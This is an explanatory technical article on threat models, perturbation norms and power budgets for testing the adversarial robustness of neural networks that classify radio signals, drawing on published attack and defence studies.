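# Threat models and perturbation norms for testing the adversarial robustness of neural networks that process radio and other signals

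## Signals, classifiers and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which can name the wrong object when a photograph is altered too slightly for a person to see. Neural networks that process radio signals sort transmissions by type, tell one transmitter from another and sense movement from reflected waves. A weak but carefully shaped disturbance can make them fail too. Anyone who tests such a network has to decide which disturbances the attacker may use, and researchers took most of their tools for deciding this from the work on images.

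### How a receiver records a signal

A radio transmitter sends information by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave. A digital receiver removes the carrier and records what remains, at regular intervals, as complex numbers called I/Q samples. The real part, I (in-phase), is the wave's projection onto a cosine at the carrier frequency, and the imaginary part, Q (quadrature), is its projection onto a sine. The magnitude of each sample gives the wave's amplitude at that instant, and the angle gives its phase.

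Take a signal of four samples: 1+j, −1+j, −1−j and 1−j, where j is the square root of −1. Each has a squared magnitude of 1² + 1² = 2. The energy of the signal is the sum of these, 8, and its average power is the energy divided by the number of samples, 2. The units are arbitrary, because turning up the receiver's amplifier would make every sample larger. For that reason radio engineers usually compare two powers instead of quoting one, and they do it in decibels (dB):

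$$10 \log_{10}(P_1/P_2)$$

A power ratio of 10 is 10 dB, a ratio of 100 is 20 dB, and a ratio of 2 is about 3 dB. A negative figure means the first power is smaller. If noise with an average power of 0.2 accompanies the four samples, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 2/0.2 = 10, or 10 dB. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a signal 20 dB weaker than another has a hundredth of its power and a tenth of its amplitude.

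### What a modulation classifier does

A modulation scheme is the rule for encoding information as changes in the wave. The four samples above are the four symbols of QPSK, which has constant amplitude and four phases, each standing for two bits. BPSK uses two phases and 8PSK uses eight, while QAM16 and QAM64 vary both amplitude and phase. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from a short sequence of I/Q samples. A radio that shares a frequency band can use the result to work out who else is transmitting there, and an eavesdropper can use it as a step towards recovering the message.

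Engineers used to build such classifiers from hand-designed statistics. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) fed the raw samples to a convolutional neural network, the type then dominant in image recognition. At low SNR, the network performed as well as the best hand-designed systems did on signals 2.5 to 5 dB stronger. Above about 5 dB SNR, the two approaches performed alike.

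The usual test bed for attacks is the public dataset RML2016.10a. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) describes the process used to create it, which is fully simulated. The digital modulation schemes carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all bit patterns are equally likely, and the analogue schemes carry an episode of the podcast *Serial*. A simulated channel (the effects of propagation on a signal) then adds clock drift, carrier-frequency drift, fading and Gaussian noise. Each example has 128 complex samples, stored as a 2 × 128 array with I in one row and Q in the other, so the network receives 256 real numbers.

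In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) used a dataset of 220,000 examples covering 11 modulations (eight digital, three analogue) at 20 SNR levels, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. That works out at 1,000 examples for each pairing of modulation and SNR. They trained on half the examples and tested on the other half.

O'Shea and West also report that they scaled each example to unit energy. Conversions between the sizes of single values and powers depend on this scaling, so the energy of the loaded arrays is worth measuring first.

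The network usually used with RML2016.10a is VT-CNN2, from the 2016 work of O'Shea and colleagues, which is small by current standards. Its first layer slides 256 small filters along the I and Q rows separately, its second combines the rows with 80 filters, a third layer of 256 neurons combines the results, and the output layer gives one score per modulation. Its often-quoted accuracy of 87.4% comes from an earlier dataset. DeepSig, which distributes both datasets, says RML2016.10a supersedes the earlier one. O'Shea and West released the network for RML2016.10a without tuning it.

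Even without an attack, VT-CNN2 makes errors that better training would not remove. O'Shea and colleagues found that at 18 dB SNR it still mistook 8PSK for QPSK, because the QPSK symbols are a subset of the 8PSK symbols and a short stretch of 8PSK signal may contain only that subset. It also confused two analogue schemes during pauses in speech, when only the carrier is transmitted. At −6 dB, the classifiers they compared got roughly half of the examples right. Accuracy averaged over all 20 SNR levels therefore mixes the effects of an attack with those of noise, and a curve for each SNR is much more informative. DeepSig now offers the old datasets for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers make their own from real data.

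### Perturbations and their size

Let x be the clean input, a list of d real numbers (256 here), y its true class and C(x) the class that the network outputs. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small, deliberate change that makes C(x + δ) wrong. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two usual aims. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x + δ) = y*, where y* is a class that the attacker chose beforehand, for instance when the attacker wants the network to classify a QPSK signal as an AM broadcast.

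"Small" needs a measure, and two are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The square of the L2 norm is the energy of the perturbation. The L∞ norm records only the largest change to any single number and ignores how many others change. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the eight real numbers in the four-sample signal by 0.1. The L∞ norm is 0.1, the energy is 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 and the L2 norm is about 0.28. The average power is 0.02, which is 20 dB below the signal and 10 dB below the noise. (Radio papers call these two comparisons the perturbation-to-signal and perturbation-to-noise ratios, PSR and PNR.) If the attacker instead puts all the energy into one number and shifts it by 0.28, the L2 norm stays the same while the L∞ norm nearly triples. In general

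$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

and with 256 numbers the two norms can differ by a factor of up to 16.

An L∞ limit of ε can apply to the I and Q components separately or to the magnitude of each complex sample. Shifting both I and Q by ε moves the complex sample by √2 ε, as *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) calculates for its own attack. The limit on separate components therefore permits twice the power (3 dB more), and a test report should state which limit it uses.

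With a norm in hand, the attacker's problem takes one of two forms. Sadeghi and Larsson start from the smallest δ, in L2, that changes the output. Most papers instead fix a budget ε and look for the most harmful perturbation within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here L is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the network does worse on the true class. The network's parameters are θ, and p is 2 or ∞. Nobody can compute an exact solution to either problem for a realistic network, so attacks approximate the solution.

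### FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations

An attacker who knows the parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each of the 256 numbers whether raising it raises the loss, and how fast. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

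Each input value changes by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the L∞ bound would increase it more. Under an L2 bound, the equivalent single step is the gradient scaled to length ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such tiny changes matter. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn. The perturbation's L∞ norm is ε regardless of n, but the change in the sum grows with n. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, and its expected effect on the sum is zero.

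Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π projects the result back inside the budget. For an L∞ bound, it clips each number to within ε of its clean value. For an L2 bound, it shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer, and the step normally follows the scaled gradient instead of its sign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search at a random point within the budget. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, to resist attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD with the same budget, so testing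 with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

FGSM and PGD both need the exact input in advance. A universal perturbation does without it: the attacker computes one vector v and adds it to everything. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, ask for two things of it, a bounded norm and a high fooling rate over the whole distribution of inputs:

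$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big[C(x+v)\neq C(x)\big] \ge 1-\kappa$$

where ξ is the budget and κ is the share of inputs that may escape. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails on an image, it finds the smallest extra push that would change the label, adds that push to v and projects back into the budget. With no pixel changed by more than 10 levels out of 255, one such vector changed the labels of 93.3% of unseen images for one network and 78.3% for another.

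Sadeghi and Larsson found a faster method for radio. They compute the gradient for a few dozen signals, scale each gradient to length 1, stack them in a matrix and take the first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. This took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the image algorithm. At a tenth of the signal's power, the resulting vector cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half, and it reduced accuracy far more than Gaussian noise of equal power.

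### What a threat model fixes

These numbers mean little unless the attacker's abilities are stated. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. The adversary's knowledge can range from the network's full parameters (a white-box attack) to little or nothing about the network (a black-box attack). The budget ε is part of the adversary's capabilities.

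The same guide argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute. In radio, the claim is trivial to refute for any classifier if nothing limits the perturbation, because a transmitter with unlimited power can drown out any signal. The result of a robustness test therefore depends in large part on the chosen limit.

### What the budget stands for in images

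Image benchmarks usually limit perturbations with an L∞ bound, which was first justified by the sensor's precision. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range, which means a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. Their best-known example used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network converted the image to real numbers.

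Budgets soon became too large for that argument to justify, and researchers justified them by human perception instead. Mądry and colleagues say that in image classification they choose the allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity", and they call for fuller notions of it in future work. Their CIFAR-10 budget was 8 pixel levels, or 8/255 (about 0.03) on a scale from 0 to 1, which has become a common choice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set their budgets so that the change would be "quasi-imperceptible". In L2 they allowed 2,000 against an average image norm of about 50,000, which is 28 dB below the image. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software toolkit for such attacks, presents ε as a trade-off because a larger value makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a human to detect.

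The bound works tolerably well as a stand-in for "a person would not notice" because pixels have a fixed range. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how attack code clips the altered image to that range, which is 0 to 255 for 8-bit pixels. The range also limits which budgets are sensible. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker with ε above half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey. A suitable ε also depends on the image set. For handwritten digits, where a pixel is essentially ink or no ink, the same researchers used 0.3 of the range, almost ten times their budget for photographs.

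Unlike images, I/Q samples have no fixed range and no human viewer. Their size depends on the distance to the transmitter, the receiver's gain and the dataset's scaling. If an example of 128 samples has unit energy, a shift of 8/255 in each of its 256 numbers has a quarter of the signal's energy. If the example is multiplied by ten, the same shift has a quarter of one percent. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, a study of modulation classifiers, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) report that L2 is the most common norm in wireless work. But they describe perturbations as "imperceptible to humans", as in image research, and one of their attack formulas confines the altered signal to values between 0 and 1. Flowers and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that ε is a proxy for human perception, which leaves open what should limit a perturbation when no person looks at the input.

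## Deciding where the attacker acts and what it knows

The limit on a perturbation depends partly on how it gets into the neural network. A program that can edit a receiver's stored data needs no transmit power, whereas distance, noise and imprecise timing hamper a device transmitting from across the street. Flowers and colleagues therefore sorted attacks on neural networks that process radio signals by where the attacker adds the perturbation, as well as by the usual criteria of the attacker's goals and knowledge.

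### Three positions

Let s be the signal that the sender transmits, H the effect of the channel between sender and receiver, and n the receiver's noise. The clean input is then x = Hs + n. An attacker with a transmitter of its own has a different channel to the receiver, G. Under attack, the network's input takes one of these forms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct access:} &\quad Hs + n + \delta \\
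\text{transmitter-side:} &\quad H(s+\delta) + n \\
\text{separate emitter:} &\quad Hs + G\delta + n
\end{aligned}$$

In a direct-access attack, the attacker adds the perturbation after the signal has passed through the channel and the receiver's electronics. The perturbation therefore reaches the network exactly as the attacker computed it, aligned with the signal sample by sample. Because the attacker never transmits it, it doesn't harm anyone else.

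In a transmitter-side attack ("self protect" in Flowers and colleagues' terms), a sender alters its own transmission so that an eavesdropper's classifier mislabels it. The perturbation is transmitted in sync with the signal and passes through the same fading and noise. However, the eavesdropper chooses where to cut the stream into 128-sample windows, so the sender can't be sure how the perturbation will line up with the network's input. The altered signal also reaches the intended receiver, where it may cause bit errors.

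In a separate-emitter attack, a separate device transmits the perturbation, which combines with the original signal only at the receiver. The attacker doesn't fully control the perturbation's delay, phase or strength on arrival. Flowers and colleagues call the friendly version "cover", in which one well-powered unit hides the transmissions of several small, cheap ones. A hostile jammer can attack in the same way. Other receivers within range also pick up the interference, unless the attacker can aim it with a directional antenna.

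Hardware limits both kinds of transmitted attack. Receivers filter out energy outside the signal's band, power amplifiers distort the signal, and the converter that digitises it rounds its values. Flowers and colleagues distinguish between knowing what input to give the classifier and being able to deliver it. A direct-access attacker is fully able to deliver that input, but the two transmitting attackers are only partly able to.

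### Direct access inside an open mobile network

An attacker could realistically have direct access in one type of mobile network, so assuming it is more than a convenience for the experimenter. The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator, mainly base stations and the software that controls them. In the open version, O-RAN, outside companies can supply some of that software as applications. xApps run on a controller that reacts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and rApps run on a slower one. Many of these applications rely on machine learning, and xApps can read their inputs from a shared database. An application that can write to the database can therefore change the inputs to another application's neural network.

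Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, gave what they describe as the first demonstration. On a laboratory network, they altered the stored data that an xApp used to classify interference, and small changes significantly lowered its accuracy. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) extended this to a malicious xApp that tampers with stored data, both spectrograms (pictures of signal power over time and frequency) and performance metrics.

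*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) argues that getting such an application installed costs an attacker far less than jamming or enrolling fake base-station equipment, and points to a study by the O-RAN security working group that mentions databases without authentication or authorisation. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes stricter security requirements. Each application needs a signed certificate, the controller must authenticate it before granting database access, and its assigned role determines what it may read or write.

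Gajjar and colleagues still consider the attack realistic. Operators vet an application when they install it, but most controllers don't monitor its behaviour afterwards, and the attacker needs only a role that grants write access where read access would do. That seems right, but the threat model depends on a compromised supplier or a configuration mistake, and testers should report which they assume.

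Attacks on xApps and rApps can seriously reduce a network's throughput. On Gajjar and colleagues' test network, the attacked xApp failed to detect a jammer. The network then kept a fixed transmission format when it should have adapted, so error rates rose and throughput fell. In an emulated network, an attack caused a power-saving rApp to switch off two of six capacity cells at peak hours, and throughput dropped sharply.

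The budget is harder to justify here than in radio transmission. An application with write access could replace a whole spectrogram, and no physical constraint limits δ. Gajjar and colleagues keep δ small so that the change is hard to perceive. In practice, the limit has to come from the operator's checks on the stored data. If there are none, a test with a small ε understates what the attacker can do.

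### Attacks over the air, and papers that test something else

The standard transmitter-side case is a sender that hides its modulation from an eavesdropper. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) studies this case, starting from an idealised "Oracle" scheme that computes a separate perturbation for each signal as the eavesdropper received it. No sender can do this, because it must choose its waveform before the channel alters it. The Oracle is a direct-access attack that serves as a bound for the realistic transmitter-side attack.

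The obvious target for a separate emitter is a receiver that identifies transmitters. Such a receiver recognises a device by the traces that small manufacturing flaws in its oscillator, amplifier and other parts leave in every transmission. An attacker nearby might send a perturbation that makes the receiver mistake one device for another. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded ten transmitters from two metres away, all using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard.

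Ma and colleagues used real recordings but added the perturbation in software, to a processed spectrogram of each recording. This omits the effects of the channel. It also means that a perturbation that works on the spectrogram may not correspond to any waveform a nearby device could send, because the spectrogram of two overlapping signals is not the sum of their spectrograms. Their success rates are for an attacker with direct access to an identification network, and are weaker evidence about an attacker with an antenna.

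Papers often describe one attacker and test another. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, describe a jammer close to the transmitter. In their experiments, however, they add a universal perturbation directly to samples from RML2016.10a, and they compute it with full knowledge of the network and its defence. The defence, which rejects inputs that don't resemble any known class closely enough, raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points when the perturbation was as strong as the noise. This result is useful for judging the defence against an attacker with direct access to the network's input. Owfi and colleagues likewise describe a hostile source of interference, but their formula, x + δ, adds the perturbation directly to the input. Readers can tell which attacker a paper tested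 by where δ enters the equation, rather than by the drawing of the antenna.

### What the attacker may know

An attacker may know up to five things: the neural network's weights, its training data, the current input, the timing and the channel. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" leave some of these unspecified. In published work, a "black-box" attacker may have the full training set but not the network, as in Sadeghi and Larsson. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), it may know the architecture and lack only the trained weights. In Ma and colleagues, it has neither the network nor the data, and in Gajjar and colleagues, it can observe the network's inputs and outputs. Results for these attackers aren't comparable, so it is better to state whether the attacker knows each of the five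 items.

Sadeghi and Larsson showed in 2018 how much an attacker could do without. They started from one that knew the weights, the exact input and the timing, and then dropped all three:

- To do without the input, they used their universal perturbation, which halved accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB.
- To do without the weights, they computed the perturbation on a substitute, a fully connected network with five hidden layers, and applied it to the convolutional VT-CNN2. It did about as much damage as one computed on VT-CNN2 itself.
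- To do without the timing, they shifted the perturbation circularly by a random amount, so that samples pushed off one end came back at the other. The shifted versions were nearly as destructive.

The circular shift is a sensible model of an emitter that repeats the same 128 samples without pause, because every window of 128 samples then contains the whole perturbation, starting at an arbitrary point.

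The attacker still had the training data, and Sadeghi and Larsson left out the channel between attacker and receiver, so these results may understate how hard it is to attack from a separate device. Later work has confirmed some of these results and qualified others.

### Weights and training data

Attacks designed on a substitute network have worked well against the target network. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) studies systems in which neural networks replace both transmitter and receiver. It found that a perturbation made for one receiver network stayed effective against four others, one of them convolutional. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) tested three types of radio system and found that their attack was only slightly weaker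 when they used a substitute.

Predicting which substitute works best is much harder. Ma and colleagues tested every pairing of six networks, made up of two convolutional networks (CNNs) and four recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Success rates ranged from 49% to 90%. They attribute this variation to how much the architectures differ, and perturbations did transfer well among the recurrent networks. But other results in their table fit this explanation poorly. Perturbations computed on one recurrent network fooled the larger CNN 87% of the time, while those computed on the smaller CNN, which has the same design minus two layers, fooled it only 52% of the time.

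(The 90% ceiling has a simple cause. A strong universal perturbation makes the classifier assign every packet to the same device. With ten devices, a tenth of the packets really do come from that one, and the classifier gets them right.)

Gajjar and colleagues' results are odd in a similar way. Their malicious application records the victim's inputs and output labels and trains a copy on them, so it needs neither weights nor training data. They compared several designs for the copy:

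| Design of the copy | Agreement with the victim | Victim's accuracy under the universal perturbation (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim | 98.9% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 37.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 72.0% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 76.4% |

The ResNet50 substitute matched the victim's outputs almost perfectly but produced the weakest attack. Even a single-layer network whose outputs differed from the victim's on more than a third of inputs produced a stronger one. Testing with one substitute is therefore poor evidence that a network is safe, and a tester should try several and report the most harmful.

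An attacker can also collect its own training data. When Ma and colleagues' attacker knew the architecture and had separate recordings of the same devices, it did nearly as well as with full knowledge. They also trained a different network on recordings from ten devices and used it as the substitute to attack a classifier for ten other devices. At a PSR of −25 dB, over 75% of packets fooled one of the recurrent classifiers. Keeping the training data secret seems to offer little protection when anybody can buy similar devices.

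### The current input and the timing

An attacker succeeds less often when it doesn't know the input. At a PSR of −40 dB and with full knowledge of the network, Ma and colleagues' input-specific attacks succeeded almost every time against two recurrent classifiers. Their universal perturbation, which is not tailored to the input, succeeded about 80% of the time against one and 60% against the other.

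How well an attacker can predict the input depends on the system. A sender that disguises its own transmission knows the signal exactly. LoRa packets from all devices begin with the same fixed preamble, and Ma and colleagues' classifier uses only that preamble. An attacker can therefore predict most of the input, which probably helps explain why one perturbation works on so many packets at such low power.

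Knowing the input is useful only if the attacker can react in time. In Gajjar and colleagues' tests, FGSM took 1.4 seconds per spectrogram with the MobileNetV2 copy and 4 seconds with the DenseNet121 copy, so 64.5% and 87.5% of the spectrograms, respectively, went unaltered. A precomputed universal perturbation has no such delay and did more harm to the network's performance. The slower rApps may decide only every few minutes, which leaves time for an input-specific attack. Computing times also depend on the attacker's hardware, and a faster machine could bring FGSM within the deadline, so slow computation is a weak reason to leave input-specific attacks out of a test.

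Input-specific perturbations also weaken when they are shifted in time relative to the classifier's window. When Flowers and colleagues simulated transmitting FGSM perturbations 12 dB below the signal, moving the window by four samples raised classification accuracy by 20%. So Sadeghi and Larsson's finding that shifts do little to weaken their universal perturbation doesn't necessarily extend to FGSM or PGD.

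Bahramali and colleagues pointed out that a defender can estimate a universal perturbation if the attacker keeps sending the same vector. The defender transmits a known pilot signal and subtracts it from what arrives, leaving an estimate of the perturbation. Subtracting that estimate from later signals removes most of the attack's effect. With this defence, a single universal vector reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.67. Bahramali and colleagues therefore trained a network to generate many different universal perturbations, which cut accuracy to 0.23 under the same kind of defence. Without any defence, the generator had no advantage over a single vector on this task.

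This weakens Sadeghi and Larsson's attack against a receiver that cooperates with the sender. It matters less for an eavesdropper, which doesn't know what the sender transmitted and so has nothing to subtract unless it sets up its own transmitter.

### The channel

Sadeghi and Larsson's attack didn't have to account for the channel, but an attacker with an antenna does. Kim and colleagues simulated a separate emitter against VT-CNN2 and found that an attack designed without regard to the channel had almost no effect at low power. Among attackers with incomplete knowledge, one that knew the channel exactly but had only 40 earlier recordings in place of the current input did better than one that knew the input but only the channel's statistics. Knowing the channel can therefore help an attacker with an antenna more than knowing the exact input. Much of the literature carefully specifies whether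 the attacker knows the input but doesn't mention the channel.

An attacker may get this kind of knowledge from inside the network. Gajjar and colleagues describe outsiders who subscribe to an open network's live analytics and can use the data to train a substitute model or steer a jammer. Such an attacker transmits from outside the network but knows much more than an ordinary jamming attacker.

### Is direct access a fair test?

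Testing with direct access is useful because it covers the other positions. If the budget limits the energy of the perturbation that reaches the network, a direct-access attacker could add any Gδ that a separate device can deliver within that budget, or any Hδ from an altered transmission. A network that withstands every direct-access perturbation within the budget therefore withstands these too. The test is also easy to run and repeat, and it needs no channel model that a critic could dispute. Flowers and colleagues call such attacks "very useful" for characterising a classifier's worst case, and Ma and colleagues give the same reason for choosing direct access.

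This only works if the test finds the worst perturbation, which a single run of FGSM won't find. The perturbation budget also has to be measured at the receiver, because a jammer that moves closer delivers more power from the same transmitter.

The main objection to assuming direct access, which Flowers and colleagues also raise, is that it presupposes a compromised receiver. An intruder with that much control could falsify the classifier's answer and might not bother with a subtle perturbation. Undefended networks usually fail the test, and their owner learns little from that about the risk from a transmitter outside the building. An owner who hardens a network against perturbations that no antenna could deliver may also lose accuracy on unperturbed signals for no benefit.

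Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different results. Passing a thorough direct-access test is strong evidence of robustness, while failing it shows that a harmful perturbation exists but not whether anyone can deliver it. In a system like O-RAN, where another program may have access to the input, the failure is enough to report on its own. Other systems also need a result from an attacker in a position that the deployment allows. The table below gives a starting point. If it is unclear whether an attacker could learn something, it is safer to assume that it can.

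| Deployment | Position | What the attacker knows | What it lacks | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application in an open radio access network, attacked by another application | Direct access | Current inputs, the victim's past answers | Weights, training data | Universal and input-specific perturbations from several substitutes, within the limits of the operator's data checks |
| Eavesdropper's modulation classifier, attacked by the sender | Transmitter-side | Its own signal | Weights, start of the classifier's window, exact channel | Input-specific perturbations with random window offsets, plus errors at the intended receiver |
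| Transmitter-identification receiver, attacked by a device nearby | Separate emitter | Protocol, fixed preamble, recordings of similar devices | Weights, arrival time, phase, exact channel | Universal perturbations added to the waveform before any processing, with random delay and phase |
| Modulation classifier in a shared band, attacked by a jammer | Separate emitter | Types of signal in use, similar training data | Weights, current input, timing, exact channel | Many different universal perturbations, passed through a simulated channel |
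| Any network, as a worst-case check | Direct access | All five items | Nothing | Many-step, input-specific perturbations |

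## Setting the budget as a power ratio

The tester has to decide how strong the perturbation may be, whichever attacker the test assumes. Radio papers mostly bound its L2 norm, because the square of that norm is energy, which a transmitter has to supply. Sadeghi and Larsson call L2 the natural choice for wireless communication for this reason. The power constraint is easiest to see when a sender disguises its own transmission. Flowers and colleagues point out that such a sender has a fixed amount of power, so any power it puts into the perturbation is lost to the message. A perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power weakens the signal by 0.4 dB, and one as strong as the signal weakens it by 3 dB.

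The L2 norm also stays the same when the channel rotates the signal's phase or when a receiver converts time samples into frequency values (with the usual scaling). The same L2 budget therefore works for networks that take either form as input, which isn't true of an L∞ budget.

### PSR and PNR

Let S, N and P be the average powers of the signal, the noise and the perturbation, all measured per complex sample at the same point in the receiver. Sadeghi and Larsson proposed two ratios, the perturbation-to-signal ratio and the perturbation-to-noise ratio:

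$$\text{PSR} = \frac{P}{S} \qquad\qquad \text{PNR} = \frac{P}{N} = \frac{P}{S}\cdot\frac{S}{N} = \text{PSR}\times\text{SNR}$$

Decibels turn the product into a sum:

$$\text{PNR}_{\text{dB}} = \text{PSR}_{\text{dB}} + \text{SNR}_{\text{dB}}$$

*Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a study of senders that hide their modulation from an eavesdropper, sets the PSR to −20 dB and tests signals with an SNR of 18 dB. Its perturbations are therefore 2 dB below the noise. At an SNR of 30 dB, the same PSR would put them 10 dB above the noise.

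A test that covers a range of SNRs can hold either the PSR or the PNR constant, but not both, and the attacker's position suggests which. If a sender alters its own transmission, the perturbation weakens along with the signal as the receiver moves away, so the PSR stays fixed. A separate emitter at a fixed distance from the receiver delivers the same power even when the sender's signal weakens. The receiver's noise doesn't change either, so the PNR stays fixed and the PSR rises.

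### Total misclassification at the noise level

Sadeghi and Larsson used PNR to report an attack tailored to each input, which came before the universal perturbation in their paper. FGSM always spends the whole budget. Their algorithm looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

1. For each class, it computes the gradient that pushes the input towards that class and scales it to length 1.
2. It finds the shortest step in that direction that changes the label, by bisection. It tries the midpoint between a length that is too short and one that is long enough, then repeats the trial on the half that contains the threshold.
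3. It keeps the class that needs the shortest step.

With direct access to VT-CNN2 and full knowledge of the network, the attack caused it to misclassify every signal at all three SNR levels tested once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB). Accuracy fell considerably even with perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise. Because PSR equals PNR minus SNR, a cleaner signal allowed the attacker to succeed with a smaller fraction of the signal's power. The algorithm computes its gradients only once, at the clean input, so a more thorough search might find even weaker perturbations that succeed.

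A tester can run a control with Gaussian noise of the same power as the adversarial perturbation to see how much of the damage comes from the perturbation's design. Flowers and colleagues did this with a network trained on RML2016.10a. FGSM at a PSR of −10 dB pushed accuracy below that of random guessing, and Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same damage.

They also found that one QAM16 signal changed label at a PSR of about −30 dB, while one BPSK signal changed only at about −15 dB, a ratio roughly 30 times higher. These are only two signals, but they suggest that testers should report accuracy for each modulation as well as the average.

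### Imperceptible to which detector?

Sadeghi and Larsson proposed calling a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" if its PNR is at most 0 dB. They based this on an analogy with image changes that a human observer doesn't notice, and didn't test any detector. Later work has treated the proposal as a definition. For example, *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) says that PNR governs imperceptibility in radio classification and sets the limit at 0 dB.

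The claim is weak unless it specifies a detector and an observation time. If an emitter keeps transmitting its perturbation at a PNR of 0 dB while the sender pauses, it doubles the power at the receiver. The average power of 128 complex noise samples has a standard deviation of 1/√128, or about 9% of the mean. The increase is 11 times as large, so a receiver that measures only power and knows its usual noise level would notice it within a single window.

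At a PNR of −10 dB, the power rises by 10%, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation in one window. Over 100 windows, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.9%, and the increase is again 11 times that. At a million samples per second, those windows last 13 milliseconds. Every further 10 dB reduction in the perturbation multiplies the necessary observation time by 100. But if the noise power is known only to within 0.5 dB (12%), no observation time is long enough to attribute a 10% rise to an attacker.

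A detector can also measure properties other than power. If an emitter repeats one universal perturbation and the carrier phase holds steady, the receiver can average aligned windows. Averaging 100 of them cuts the noise power by a factor of 100 and leaves the perturbation intact, which raises the PNR by 20 dB. Flowers and colleagues found that an FGSM perturbation is recognizable by its shape. BPSK carries its information in the I samples, so the Q samples in their example showed the perturbation almost alone, as an easily identifiable box-shaped trace.

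A PNR of 0 dB is a convenient reference level, but it doesn't show that an attack would go unnoticed. A paper that claims stealth should name a detector, give it a realistic observation time and report how often it detects the attack.

### One conversion in full

Attack code needs an L2 bound, and the examples in RML2016.10a contain signal and noise already mixed. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, derive the bound from the SNR label. Signal and noise are independent, so their powers add up to the power of the stored example. Dividing S + N by N gives SNR + 1, so the noise accounts for a share 1/(SNR + 1) of the stored energy. The bound is therefore

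$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\text{PNR}\cdot\|x\|_2^2}{\text{SNR}+1}}$$

where PNR and SNR are plain ratios and not decibels.

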